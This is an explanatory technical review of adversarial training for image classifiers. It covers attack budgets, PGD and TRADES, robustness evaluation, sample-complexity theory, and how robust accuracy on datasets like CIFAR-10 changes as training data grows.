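# Does adversarial training keep improving with more data? Dataset size, robust accuracy and the gap to human vision

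## What robust accuracy is and what a plateau would mean

Adversarial training teaches a classifier, usually one for images, to keep its answer when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. It works only partly, as the resulting classifiers still misclassify many attacked images that people recognise easily. One proposed explanation is that they were trained on too few examples. Whether more examples would help depends on how accuracy under attack grows with the size of the training set, and on what counts as a plateau.

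### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known one, made by adding a pattern too faint for people to see to a photograph of a panda. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) shows the picture before and after the change. It still looks like a panda, but the image classifier GoogLeNet labels it a gibbon. The added pattern resembles noise, but the attacker computes it from the gradient of the model's loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change increases the loss, and the attacker moves every value by the same small amount in that direction.

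The perturbation budget, written ε, caps how much the attacker can change the image. Images usually store each colour value as a whole number, or level, from 0 to 255. Under the maximum norm (ℓ∞), a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 levels. Under the Euclidean norm (ℓ2), the budget caps the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly. An image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each contains 3,072 numbers. A Euclidean budget of 128/255 allows a change of 128 levels in one of these numbers, or about 2.3 levels in all of them. A budget of 36/255, a usual choice in work on provable robustness, allows about 0.65 of a level in all of them. Changing every number by 8 levels gives a Euclidean length of about 443/255, so accuracies at these three budgets are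 for problems of very different difficulty.

Researchers choose budgets that should not change an image's true class, as *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains for its own budgets. This assumes that people would still see the same class, and experiments with people have since cast doubt on that for some images at 8/255.

### Training against an attacker

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged.

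Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that most later work uses, a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct class, f the classifier with weights θ, L the loss and δ the perturbation. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted perturbation that gives the highest loss, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep even that loss low. Without the inner maximum, the formula describes ordinary training. The expectation is over the whole distribution 𝒟 of images, but a trainer has only a finite sample from it and minimises the average over that sample. A model can do well on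 the sample and badly on the distribution, which is why the size of the training set matters.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the trainer approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats

$$\delta^{t}=\mathrm{proj}_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size and proj pulls any change that has left the budget back to its edge. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, which is common practice. One training step then goes as follows. The program takes a batch of images, for instance 1,024 of them, and gives each a random perturbation inside the budget. It computes the gradient and shifts every colour value by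 two levels in the direction that raises the loss. Where a value now lies more than eight levels from the original, the program sets it back to eight. After ten such rounds it computes the loss on the attacked images, with their correct labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The next batch meets slightly different weights, so the attack has to start over. All this makes a training step about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one, by the count of Bartoldson and colleagues.

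One-step attacks, like the one used on the panda, take less compute than PGD but can't replace it in training, at least at large perturbation budgets. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks, the networks learned to fit the narrow set of examples that the attack produces and had no resistance to PGD.

Many later models, including those of Bartoldson and colleagues, replace the plain loss with TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). One of its terms penalises wrong answers on unmodified images, and the other penalises any difference between the model's output on an image and its output on the attacked version. A weight on the second term sets how much clean accuracy the trainer gives up for robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised that weight from 0.1 to 5 on a standard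 set of small photographs, with the number of training images fixed, robust accuracy against PGD rose from about 27% to 51% and clean accuracy fell from 91% to 82%. Two points on a graph of robust accuracy against dataset size are therefore comparable only if this weight, or its equivalent, was tuned with similar care at both.

### Bounds from above and from below

Computing robust accuracy exactly would require searching through every permitted perturbation of every test image. Croce and colleagues point out that this is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for neural networks with a single layer. Researchers can instead calculate upper and lower bounds.

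Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy. A successful attack on an image shows that the model isn't robust there, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound because it counts only the test images for which a proof rules out every successful attack within the budget, and images without a proof may also be safe. The two bounds are close for one model of handwritten digits trained with certification in mind. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives it a proven lower bound of 93.32% and an attack-based upper bound of 93.96%. The gap between the bounds is usually much wider, and Croce and colleagues consider the upper bound the tighter of the two. Certificates often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for models not trained for certification.

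The upper bound is too high when the attack is weak, though, and published evaluations have often used weak attacks. The photograph classifier of Mądry and colleagues scored 50.0% against PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. Croce and Hein later tested a released version with a reported accuracy of 47.04% and measured 44.04%, a mild correction compared with some of their others. Of the 49 deterministic models they evaluated, all but one did worse than the original papers had claimed. Thirteen did worse by more than ten points, and one dropped from 66.9% to 26.93%.

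They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and differ in the loss they maximise. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, which helps against models whose gradients are uninformative. A test image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The settings are the same for every model, so nobody can tune the attack badly, either accidentally or deliberately.

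RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It fixes the attack budgets at 8/255 in the maximum norm and 0.5 (about 128/255) in the Euclidean norm for small photographs, and at 4/255 in the maximum norm for large ones. It excludes models that defeat standard attacks without being more robust, such as those that randomise their answers. If another attack lowers a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard shows that result too. It also marks entries that used extra training data, which gives a clear advantage. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind, but criticises it for listing no ordinary, non-robust models for comparing clean accuracies.

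The choice of bound can affect how robust accuracy appears to change with dataset size. A weak attack can overestimate it along the whole curve, by different amounts at different dataset sizes. A certified curve may flatten because the proof technique has reached its limit, even though the classifier is still improving.

### Datasets and learning curves

Most of the evidence comes from four collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits. Most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that this makes robustness in the maximum norm unusually easy to achieve. SVHN contains digits cropped from street-level photographs of house numbers. ImageNet, in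 its usual version, has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, at much higher resolution. The standard test is CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Researchers had worked on it for a decade when Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% robust accuracy in 2024.

Sample complexity is the number of training examples that a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues asked how the sample complexity of robust classification compares with that of the ordinary kind, and the survey by Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), *It Is All About Data*, which covers 77 papers, concludes that a model needs more examples to be both accurate and robust than to be accurate alone. A learning curve turns the same relation round and plots accuracy, or error, against the number of training examples. (Some papers use the name for accuracy plotted against training time, which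 is a different graph.)

Learning curves often follow a power law. In terms of error on the test set, with n training examples,

$$\text{error}(n)\approx c+a\,n^{-b}$$

The term with n shrinks as the dataset grows, at a speed set by the exponent b, and c is the error that remains with unlimited data. *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines* (2020) describes three regions of the curve, and its description applies well beyond drug response. Error starts near random guessing, where there is too little data to learn much, then follows the power law, then gradually approaches c. This form is convenient, but Viering and Loog (2021) reviewed the literature in *The Shape of Learning Curves* and found no universal model. Some learners even get worse with more data.

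### What "plateau" can mean

The claim that robust accuracy has plateaued may mean any of three things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

In the most literal sense, a plateau means that the curve is flat at today's dataset sizes, so doubling the number of training images makes no measurable difference to robust accuracy. An experiment can settle this within the precision of the test: CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about half a point, and a smaller gain can go unnoticed. Whether the curve is flat also depends on the model and training recipe. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against PGD learned nothing useful and gave every image the same label. No amount of extra data would have raised these networks' accuracy, though a wider network could learn from the same images.

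A weaker claim is that accuracy still rises, but by less with each doubling of the data. Any power-law curve does this from the start, including one that eventually reaches 100%. If the exponent b is 0.5, a doubling removes 29% of the error that more data can remove. If b is 0.1, it removes under 7%, and halving that error takes 1,024 times as many examples. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) connects such small exponents with high-dimensional problems, and images are high-dimensional. But gains per doubling do not always shrink. In Prach and Lampert's *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), certified robust accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 rose by about five points with every doubling of the CIFAR-10 training subset. Such a curve is not a plateau, even though the gain per added image falls steeply.

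Another claim is that the curve tends to a limit below 100%, so that c is greater than zero. This claim is about dataset sizes that no one has trained on, and it is hard to check from the sizes people have used. For example, two hypothetical curves could both start at 50% robust accuracy with 50,000 images, but one has a limit of 90%, about where Bartoldson and colleagues put it for CIFAR-10, and the other has a limit of 100%.

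| Training images | Limit 90%, exponent 0.1 | Limit 100%, exponent 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 100,000 | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| 1.6 million | 61.7% | 62.1% |
| 51.2 million | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Unlimited | 90% | 100% |

The two curves differ by less than the test's sampling error after five doublings, and by little more than a point after ten. Neither is flat anywhere in the table. A predicted limit therefore depends heavily on the choice of formula, unless other evidence supports it.

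Such evidence could come from the test itself. If an attack within the budget changes an image so much that people no longer see its original class, even a classifier that recognized images perfectly would be marked wrong on it, and the limit would not be a defect of training. Whether adversarial training keeps improving with more data is therefore three questions. The first is how much robust accuracy still rises at the dataset sizes people can now train on. The second is how many points another doubling of the data adds, and at what model size and data quality. The third is whether the curve ends below 100% because of how classifiers learn or because some attacked images no longer match their labels.

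## Why a robust classifier can need more examples

Robust accuracy may start low because a classifier needs more training examples to resist an attacker than to classify unmodified inputs. Several proofs show that even the best possible learner can need these extra examples. The proofs use artificial data with a true rule chosen in advance, so they can separate a shortage of examples from a weak network or a poor training recipe. It is less clear how much they explain about photographs.

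### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt and colleagues studied two clouds of points in d dimensions, where d plays the part of the number of colour values in an image. One class has its centre at a vector θ, the other at −θ. To make an example, toss a fair coin for the class y, which is +1 or −1, and then draw

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g,\qquad g\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

The vector θ has length √d, so the class typically shifts a coordinate by about 1, up or down. Schmidt and colleagues let the noise level σ grow in proportion to d^{1/4}. When d is very large, the noise hides the signal in any single coordinate, so a classifier has to add up weak evidence from many of them.

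One training example is enough to classify new inputs with 99% accuracy if the noise is small enough. The classifier multiplies the example x by its label y to get the vector w = yx, then classifies each new input x′ by the sign of the inner product of w and x′, which is the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products. Both vectors contain θ, which contributes θ·θ = d to the sum. The largest noise term is the inner product of the two noise vectors, which is typically about σ²√d in size. If σ is c·d^{1/4}, this term is about c²d, so the signal is 1/c² times as large as the noise in any number of dimensions. A small enough c therefore keeps the error rate at or below 1%.

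Suppose an attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε. The most damaging change moves each coordinate against the sign of its weight in w, which lowers the inner product by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. After one example the weights are mostly noise of size σ, so this loss is roughly εσd, against a signal of d. The attack therefore works once ε exceeds about 1/σ, a threshold that shrinks as the dimension grows. On ordinary inputs the errors in the weights largely cancel, because each is as likely to raise the inner product as to lower it, but the attacker makes them all lower it at once.

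More examples reduce the errors in the weights. Averaging yx over n examples cuts the noise in each weight to σ/√n and the attacker's gain to about εσd/√n. That falls below d when n exceeds roughly ε²σ², which is ε²√d up to a constant. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the averaged classifier has a robust error of at most 1% if

$$n \;\ge\; C\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}\qquad\text{for}\quad \tfrac14 d^{-1/4}\le\varepsilon\le\tfrac14$$

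Below this range of budgets a single example still suffices.

A better learning algorithm could reduce the number of examples needed only slightly. If n is at most a constant times ε²√d / log d, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is almost as bad as giving every input the same label. This lower bound on the number of examples differs from the upper bound only by constants and a factor of log d.

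The proof of the lower bound looks at what the training examples reveal about θ. Suppose that θ itself came from a standard Gaussian distribution. After n examples, Bayes' rule gives a Gaussian posterior for θ with mean

$$\mu=\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}\,\bar z,\qquad \bar z=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i$$

Given the training data, a new positive input comes from a Gaussian centred at μ, and a new negative input comes from a Gaussian of the same spread centred at −μ. The attacker subtracts μ from every positive input and adds it to every negative one. Both distributions are then centred at the origin and identical, so every classifier gets half the inputs wrong on average.

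This attack stays within the budget as long as no coordinate of μ is larger than ε. With few examples, μ is close to zero because the data have barely moved the estimate of θ from its starting point. The coordinates of μ have a typical size of √(n/(n+σ²)), and the largest of the d coordinates is about √(2 log d) times that. Requiring the largest coordinate to stay below ε gives the bound and its dependence on log d.

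The attacker in this proof computes one perturbation per class from the training data, without looking at the classifier, so the same perturbations work against every model trained on those examples. Similarly, an adversarial example made for one neural network often fools another. The bound also depends only on the information in the training examples, so a larger network or more computing time would not lower it.

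For images, the important factor is √d. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so √d is about 55. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet, has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. At the same ε, the model would need 7 times as many examples for the larger images.

The absolute numbers are much less useful. With the proof's constant of 64 and ε = ¼, the upper bound is about 222 examples for 3,072 dimensions and about 1,550 for 150,528. Yet networks trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images still fail on many attacked test images. The lower bound is even further from practice. With ε still at ¼ and σ as large as the proof allows for learning from one example, the bound exceeds one example only above a hundred billion dimensions. The theorem proves that the gap between robust and ordinary learning grows without limit as the dimension grows, but it doesn't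 set a minimum number of photographs for any real dataset.

### When the extra cost disappears

High dimension alone does not create the gap. In the second model of Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is either +1 or −1, much as most pixels of an MNIST digit are nearly white or nearly black. One class has a fixed pattern of signs, and the other has the opposite pattern. Each coordinate of an example independently agrees with its class pattern with probability ½ + τ. A single training example is again enough for a clean error of at most 1%, provided τ is at least of order d^{-1/4}. In 3,072 dimensions, the proof requires coordinates that agree with the pattern about 67% of the time.

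Robustness is still harder to achieve with a linear classifier here. If ε exceeds 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, regardless of the number of training examples. If ε is of order τ, a linear learner needs on the order of √d / log d examples, about as many as in the Gaussian model.

But replacing each coordinate by its sign before classifying removes the need for extra examples. An attacker who can change each coordinate by at most ε, where ε is below 1, can move a +1 towards zero but not past it, so taking the sign restores the original input exactly. The classifier learned from one example then has a robust error of at most 1% for any such ε. This step doesn't work in the Gaussian model, because its coordinates can take any value and rounding can't recover them.

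Schmidt and colleagues tested this on real images by building a fixed thresholding layer into a network. On MNIST, the network needed far fewer training examples to reach a given robust accuracy, and it came close to the best published robustness for changes of up to 0.1 of the pixel range. On CIFAR-10, the layer made no significant difference, which fits the theory, since colour photographs use the whole range of values. The experiment is good evidence that the form of the data affects how many examples a robust classifier needs, and that a suitable architecture can reduce that number.

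The number of examples needed also depends on the distance between the classes. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) studies classes that a flat boundary can separate with a margin r on either side, and an attacker whose budget is also r. For some such distributions in d dimensions, a learner needs at least on the order of d/β examples to reach a robust error of β, but fewer to reach the same ordinary error. If the margin exceeds the budget by some fixed amount γ, the number of examples need not depend on the dimension. Many boundaries are then robust, so the learner no longer has to find almost exactly the right one.

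The number of examples needed can also change abruptly with how many bits an attacker can flip. Xiong and colleagues describe work by Gourdeau and colleagues on learning rules that require several features to be present together in a string of d bits. The number of examples needed grows as a polynomial in d if the attacker can flip at most about log d bits, and faster than any polynomial if the attacker can flip more.

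### A robust rule that is too irregular to learn

In the Gaussian model, learning a robust classifier takes about √d times as many examples as learning a standard one. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert construct a family of problems for which this factor is exponential in d, even though each problem has a perfectly robust classifier and a perfectly accurate one is trivial to learn.

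The construction starts from the size of the training set, n, and sets the dimension to

$$d=\lceil \log_2 n\rceil+7$$

For n = 50,000, the size of CIFAR-10, this gives d = 23. The first 22 coordinates of an input are independent fair coin tosses with values +1 or −1, so each input sits at one of 2²² = 4,194,304 corners of a hypercube. A function φ assigns a class to every corner, and it may be any function at all. The last coordinate has a tiny magnitude η and the same sign as the class:

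$$x_{23}=\eta\,\varphi(x_1,\dots,x_{22}),\qquad y=\mathrm{sign}(x_{23})$$

Anyone who knew φ could classify robustly by taking the signs of the first 22 coordinates, which no perturbation smaller than 1 can flip, and looking up the corresponding corner in φ. A learner that needs only clean accuracy can ignore φ and read the sign of the last coordinate, which is right every time on clean data.

An attacker with a budget of just η can set the last coordinate to zero, so the learner has to classify by the corner alone. The 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of the corners, and since φ may be any function, knowing the classes of those corners doesn't help the learner predict the others. Averaged over all possible φ, it classifies half of the unseen corners correctly. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 50.6%, while its clean accuracy can be 100%.

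This example also shows how misleading a flat learning curve can be. A learner that memorises the class of every corner it has seen and guesses on the rest reaches a robust accuracy of about 50.6% with 50,000 examples and about 51.2% with 100,000. On a test of 10,000 inputs, that gain is close to the sampling error. With enough examples the learner would still reach 100%, but it would need roughly 6.7 million to reach 90%, and each further coordinate in the hypercube would double that number.

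Prach and Lampert also show that an exponential number of examples is always enough, under mild conditions. Suppose that all inputs lie in a cube with sides of length 1, and that some classifier withstands every change of up to r per coordinate. Then

$$n\;\ge\;37\,\lceil 1/r\rceil^{d}$$

training examples give an average robust accuracy of at least 99% against changes of up to r/2. The learner can be as simple as the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the class of the closest training example.

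The proof starts from the fact that inputs of different classes must be at least 2r apart, since otherwise the robust classifier would have to give two labels to a point between them. Any training example within r of a test input therefore has the right class. After an attack of size r/2, the input is still within 1.5r of that example and at least 1.5r from every example of another class. If the cube is divided into small boxes with sides of length r, this many training examples leave less than a 1% chance that a new input lands in a box that contains none.

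For CIFAR-10 images and r = 8/255, the bound has more than 4,600 digits. It shows that enough data would solve the problem in principle, but no dataset could approach that size.

### Small but useful directions in CIFAR-10

The hypercube has large coordinates that are hard to learn from and one tiny coordinate that identifies the class. Prach and Lampert looked for the same combination in CIFAR-10 using its 3,072 principal components, which are perpendicular directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the images vary along them. They kept some components, deleted the rest, turned the result back into images, and trained two networks on those images.

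One was an ordinary convolutional network. The other was restricted so that its output can never change by more than its input does, which lets researchers prove that it is robust on many individual images. Its results are certified robust accuracies for perturbations with a Euclidean norm of up to 36/255.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | Certified robust accuracy, training images | Certified robust accuracy, test images |
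|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |

Removing the first 512 components leaves only about 2% of the variance, but the ordinary network still classified about 85% of the test images correctly. With only the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance, it classified 39% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The signal in those components was too small for robust classification of even the training images.

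The opposite happened with the first 16 components, which hold most of the variance. The restricted network could fit them robustly, reaching 64% on the training images and 97% when Prach and Lampert switched off the usual random cropping and flipping. But it generalized poorly, reaching only 31% on test images.

Joining these two groups gives a dataset that resembles the hypercube. An ordinary network reaches 86% accuracy on it, while certified robust accuracy is only 35%. Compared with using the full images, removing components 17 to 512 lowers clean accuracy by 8 points and certified robust accuracy by 27 points. Removing everything above 512 instead lowers them by 3 points and 1 point, respectively. So the robust classifier gets nearly all its accuracy from the first 512 components and can hardly use the small directions that the ordinary network uses so well.

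Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues had proposed the general idea in 2019, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. As Prach and Lampert describe it, they suggested that adversarial examples may exist because of the data, rather than directly because of how people train models. The data contain non-robust features, which help to classify new images but which an attacker can easily change. Training for clean accuracy encourages a network to use them. Ilyas and colleagues counted any function from images to numbers as a feature, a definition that Prach and Lampert consider too broad to explain much about a dataset. Principal components are a much narrower choice, since each is a fixed direction that anyone can compute from the images.

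Non-robust features explain how clean accuracy can be high while robust accuracy is low. An ordinary learner can use both robust and non-robust features. A robust learner can't rely on the small, non-robust ones, and if the remaining features are harder to learn, it needs more examples. Deleting the non-robust features doesn't make the others easier to learn. In the hypercube, the learner would still have the same 22 coordinates and the same unknown function φ. On CIFAR-10, certified robust accuracy was 61% with the small components removed and 62% with them present.

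The experiment has limits. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, so an attack-based measurement might have shown a smaller drop than the one from 62% to 35%. An attacker also can't necessarily erase a feature that accounts for little of the variance, because that depends on how far apart the classes lie along it. Prach and Lampert made the dataset that most resembles the hypercube by removing the middle components. The original images include those components, and networks do learn robust features from them with 50,000 examples, so CIFAR-10 is a much milder case than the hypercube.

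### Bounds that hold for every distribution

The theorems so far concern particular distributions. Learning theory also has results that hold for all distributions, and these seem at first to contradict the earlier theorems. They measure the richness of a family of classifiers, such as all linear ones, by its VC dimension, V, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. If the family contains a perfect classifier, an ordinary learner needs on the order of V/β examples in the worst case to reduce its error to β.

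*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that a finite V does not guarantee robust learning by a proper learner, which is one that must output a member of the family. The paper gives a family with a VC dimension of at most 1 for which no proper learner succeeds, however many examples it gets. Adversarial training is roughly a proper learner, since it looks for the weights of one network that give the lowest robust error on the training set.

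They also proved that an improper learner, which may combine several members of the family, can learn robustly whenever V is finite, though their bound on the number of examples could be exponential in V. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that a number of examples proportional to V is enough, whatever perturbations the attacker uses. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that, in the worst case, robust learning with an improper learner needs the same number of examples as ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Their result also covers families with no perfectly robust member, where the learner is compared with the best member.

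Both methods train many robust classifiers on random parts of the training set and take a majority vote. Any one of these classifiers may have a weak spot near most test inputs, but the weak spots differ between classifiers. Montasser shows that, for a typical test input, even the perturbation that fools the most classifiers fools only a small share of them, which shrinks roughly as V/n, so the majority vote is still correct.

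Montasser's voting method trains a number of classifiers that may be exponential in V. He also proves that for some families, no method that relies on such training can work with fewer, even with unlimited examples.

These results are compatible with the Gaussian model because ordinary learning already needs many examples in the worst case. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of about d, so the general bound is on the order of d examples, with or without an attacker. The two Gaussian clouds are an unusually easy problem, on which ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning about √d, both below the bound. The hypercube is compatible too. The family of all functions on its corners has a VC dimension of 2²², and an ordinary learner avoids needing that many examples only because the last coordinate reveals the class. With an attacker, the learner can no longer rely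 on that coordinate and faces the general case.

The failure of proper learners matters for reading learning curves because it shows that the training method can keep robust accuracy low even with unlimited data, when another method would succeed on the same examples. Nobody has shown that this happens with neural networks on photographs. The known example is a specially built family, and the theory does not establish how common such families are.

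### From artificial data to photographs

The artificial distributions show that a classifier can have high clean accuracy and low robust accuracy even when a robust classifier exists and the learner has made the best use of its examples. A shortage of data could therefore explain low robust accuracy on photographs too. Some other explanations rely on theorems that limit the robustness of every classifier, however much training data it has. Schmidt and colleagues object that such limits would also apply to human vision, so they can't explain why people recognise attacked images that networks do not.

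The Gaussian model's factor of 7 between small and large photographs is a poor forecast for ImageNet, because the model gives every new coordinate its own independent noise, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph are alike. If each pixel of an image is turned into a block of 49 identical ones, √d rises by a factor of 7, but the problem gets no harder. A classifier can average each block, and an attacker who changes every pixel by at most ε changes the average by at most ε. Xiong and colleagues criticise this literature for relying on simple synthetic distributions with unrealistic assumptions. They cite a supporting experiment by Shafahi and colleagues, in which MNIST digits enlarged to the dimension of CIFAR-10 still gave more robust classifiers than CIFAR-10 did.

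A better measure may be the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which images really vary. Prach and Lampert estimated it for CIFAR-10 from how slowly the distance to the nearest training image shrinks as the dataset grows, and obtained about 28. That is far below 3,072, but the nearest-neighbour rule would still need far too many images to be practical. Halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes about 270 million (2²⁸) times as many images. Bringing typical neighbours within a Euclidean distance of about 1, with each colour value scaled from 0 to 1, would take at least 10³¹ images. Networks do better than this rule because they generalise beyond the immediate surroundings of each training image, but the estimate does not show how much better.

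The lower bounds also assume a learner with no prior knowledge of what to look for. In the Gaussian model they hold for an algorithm that must work for most values of θ, and in the hypercube they average over every possible φ. Real images follow far more regular rules than a random φ. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an algorithm with the right prior knowledge could need fewer examples, and that real images may have less noise than their model. Thresholding uses such knowledge successfully on MNIST, but useful knowledge has been harder to find for colour photographs. Although convolution, which builds in the idea that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image, helps ordinary networks a great deal, a certified convolutional network in Prach and Lampert's experiments did about as well as one without convolution when both trained for long enough.

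One measurement on CIFAR-10 does fit a shortage of examples better than a shortage of capacity. With all components present, the certified network was robust on 93% of its training images, so it had the capacity to fit them, but on just 62% of the test images. The ordinary network's accuracy fell only from 100% on training images to 94% on test images. Prach and Lampert add that this holds for the present amount of data, and that much larger datasets would probably need larger networks too.

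## Robust accuracy as the original training set grows

The most direct test of whether a classifier needs more training images is to retrain it on fewer. In such experiments on CIFAR-10, certified robust accuracy is still rising at the full 50,000 images. Several other papers report that more data can do harm. Most of these measure accuracy on unmodified images rather than under attack, and their main results come from models simple enough to analyse mathematically.

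### Training on parts of a dataset

Schmidt and colleagues trained convolutional networks on growing subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Every subset kept the balance between the classes, and each larger subset contained all the images in the smaller ones, which reduces the effect of chance in the sampling. At each size, they trained networks against PGD with several perturbation budgets and tested them all against a 20-step PGD attack. They kept the best result because they wanted to measure how much robust accuracy the images allow, regardless of which network achieves it. This choice slightly overstates robust accuracy at every dataset size.

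On all three datasets, the networks needed far more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it on unmodified images. The gap is clearest on SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images and is the only one of the three large enough for its curves to level off. Clean accuracy reached its maximum with many fewer images than robust accuracy did, so collecting images only until clean accuracy levels off would leave robust accuracy below its maximum.

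The later levelling-off of robust accuracy on SVHN is harder to interpret. Schmidt and colleagues needed a larger network to do well against the larger perturbations on this dataset, so network size was already affecting the results. A still larger network might have kept improving on the same images.

Subset experiments can also confound dataset size with training time. Halving the number of images halves the training steps in each epoch, or pass through the data, so a network trained on a small subset for the usual number of epochs gets less training as well as less varied data. Prach and Lampert, in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, removed this difference in training time by training on one eighth of the data for eight times as many epochs.

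Most of their networks were 1-Lipschitz, a restriction that makes it possible to certify robustness. In these networks, a perturbation of Euclidean length ε can change the difference between two class scores by at most √2·ε. If the correct class's score exceeds every other score by more than that, no attack of length ε or less can succeed. At the usual radius of 36/255, the required margin is about 0.2.

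These runs, which held computation constant, produced the gain of about five points of certified robust accuracy per doubling of the training set on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert repeated the experiment on MNIST and on CIFAR-100, which has as many photographs as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes. On CIFAR-100, the curve is almost flat at the smallest sizes, where the networks do little better than guessing, and then starts to climb. On MNIST, it flattens as it approaches 100%. Prach and Lampert interpret the three sets of results as parts of one S-shaped curve against the logarithm of the number of images, with CIFAR-10 on the steep middle part, although no single dataset covers the whole curve.

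The steep part can't continue for long. At five points per doubling, a network that starts from 62% with 50,000 images would reach 90% with about 2.4 million and pass 100% before ten million. One simple S-shaped alternative is the logistic curve

$$p(n)=\frac{1}{1+(n_0/n)^{k}}$$

where n₀ is the number of images at which accuracy is 50%. If it passes through 62% at 50,000 images with the same slope, k is about 0.3, and it reaches 90% only at about 13 million images. For large n its error shrinks like n^{-0.3}, so this curve is also a power law in its upper part, with no limit below 100%. The measured subsets cover too little of the curve to choose between such formulas.

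### Why equal doublings might give equal gains

Prach and Lampert say that they do not know why accuracy rises in a straight line against the logarithm of the dataset size, but they offer two intuitions. Suppose that the answer on a test image depends only on its k nearest training images. When a new image joins the training set as number n, the chance that it is among those k is k/n. Adding up these chances while the set grows from n₁ to n₂ gives

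$$\sum_{i=n_1+1}^{n_2}\frac{k}{i}\;\approx\; k\ln\frac{n_2}{n_1}$$

Going from 25,000 images to 50,000 therefore yields about as many useful replacements as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Each doubling raises robust accuracy by the same amount if a replacement helps equally at any dataset size, but the gains shrink if replacements help less as the neighbours get closer.

The other intuition is based on the distance from a test image to the nearest training image. Prach and Lampert estimate that CIFAR-10 images vary in about 28 directions, in which case each doubling of the training set shortens this distance by only about 2.4%. Over the range of sizes in these experiments, the distance therefore falls almost linearly with the logarithm of n. They also found that the 1-Lipschitz networks did better, on average, on test images with a close training image, at least when they measured closeness by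 angle. Both intuitions are suggestive at best, because they treat the network roughly as a nearest-neighbour rule, which it isn't.

When Prach and Lampert kept the dataset fixed and trained for more epochs, certified robust accuracy rose, but much less than it did with extra images, and each further doubling of the epochs helped less. They expect extra computation to help more when there are more images to train on. Longer training on fixed data still helped in these runs, which is evidence against the possibility that extra epochs damaged the networks trained on the smallest subsets and made the subset curves look steeper than they are.

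### Good fits that do not carry over to new images

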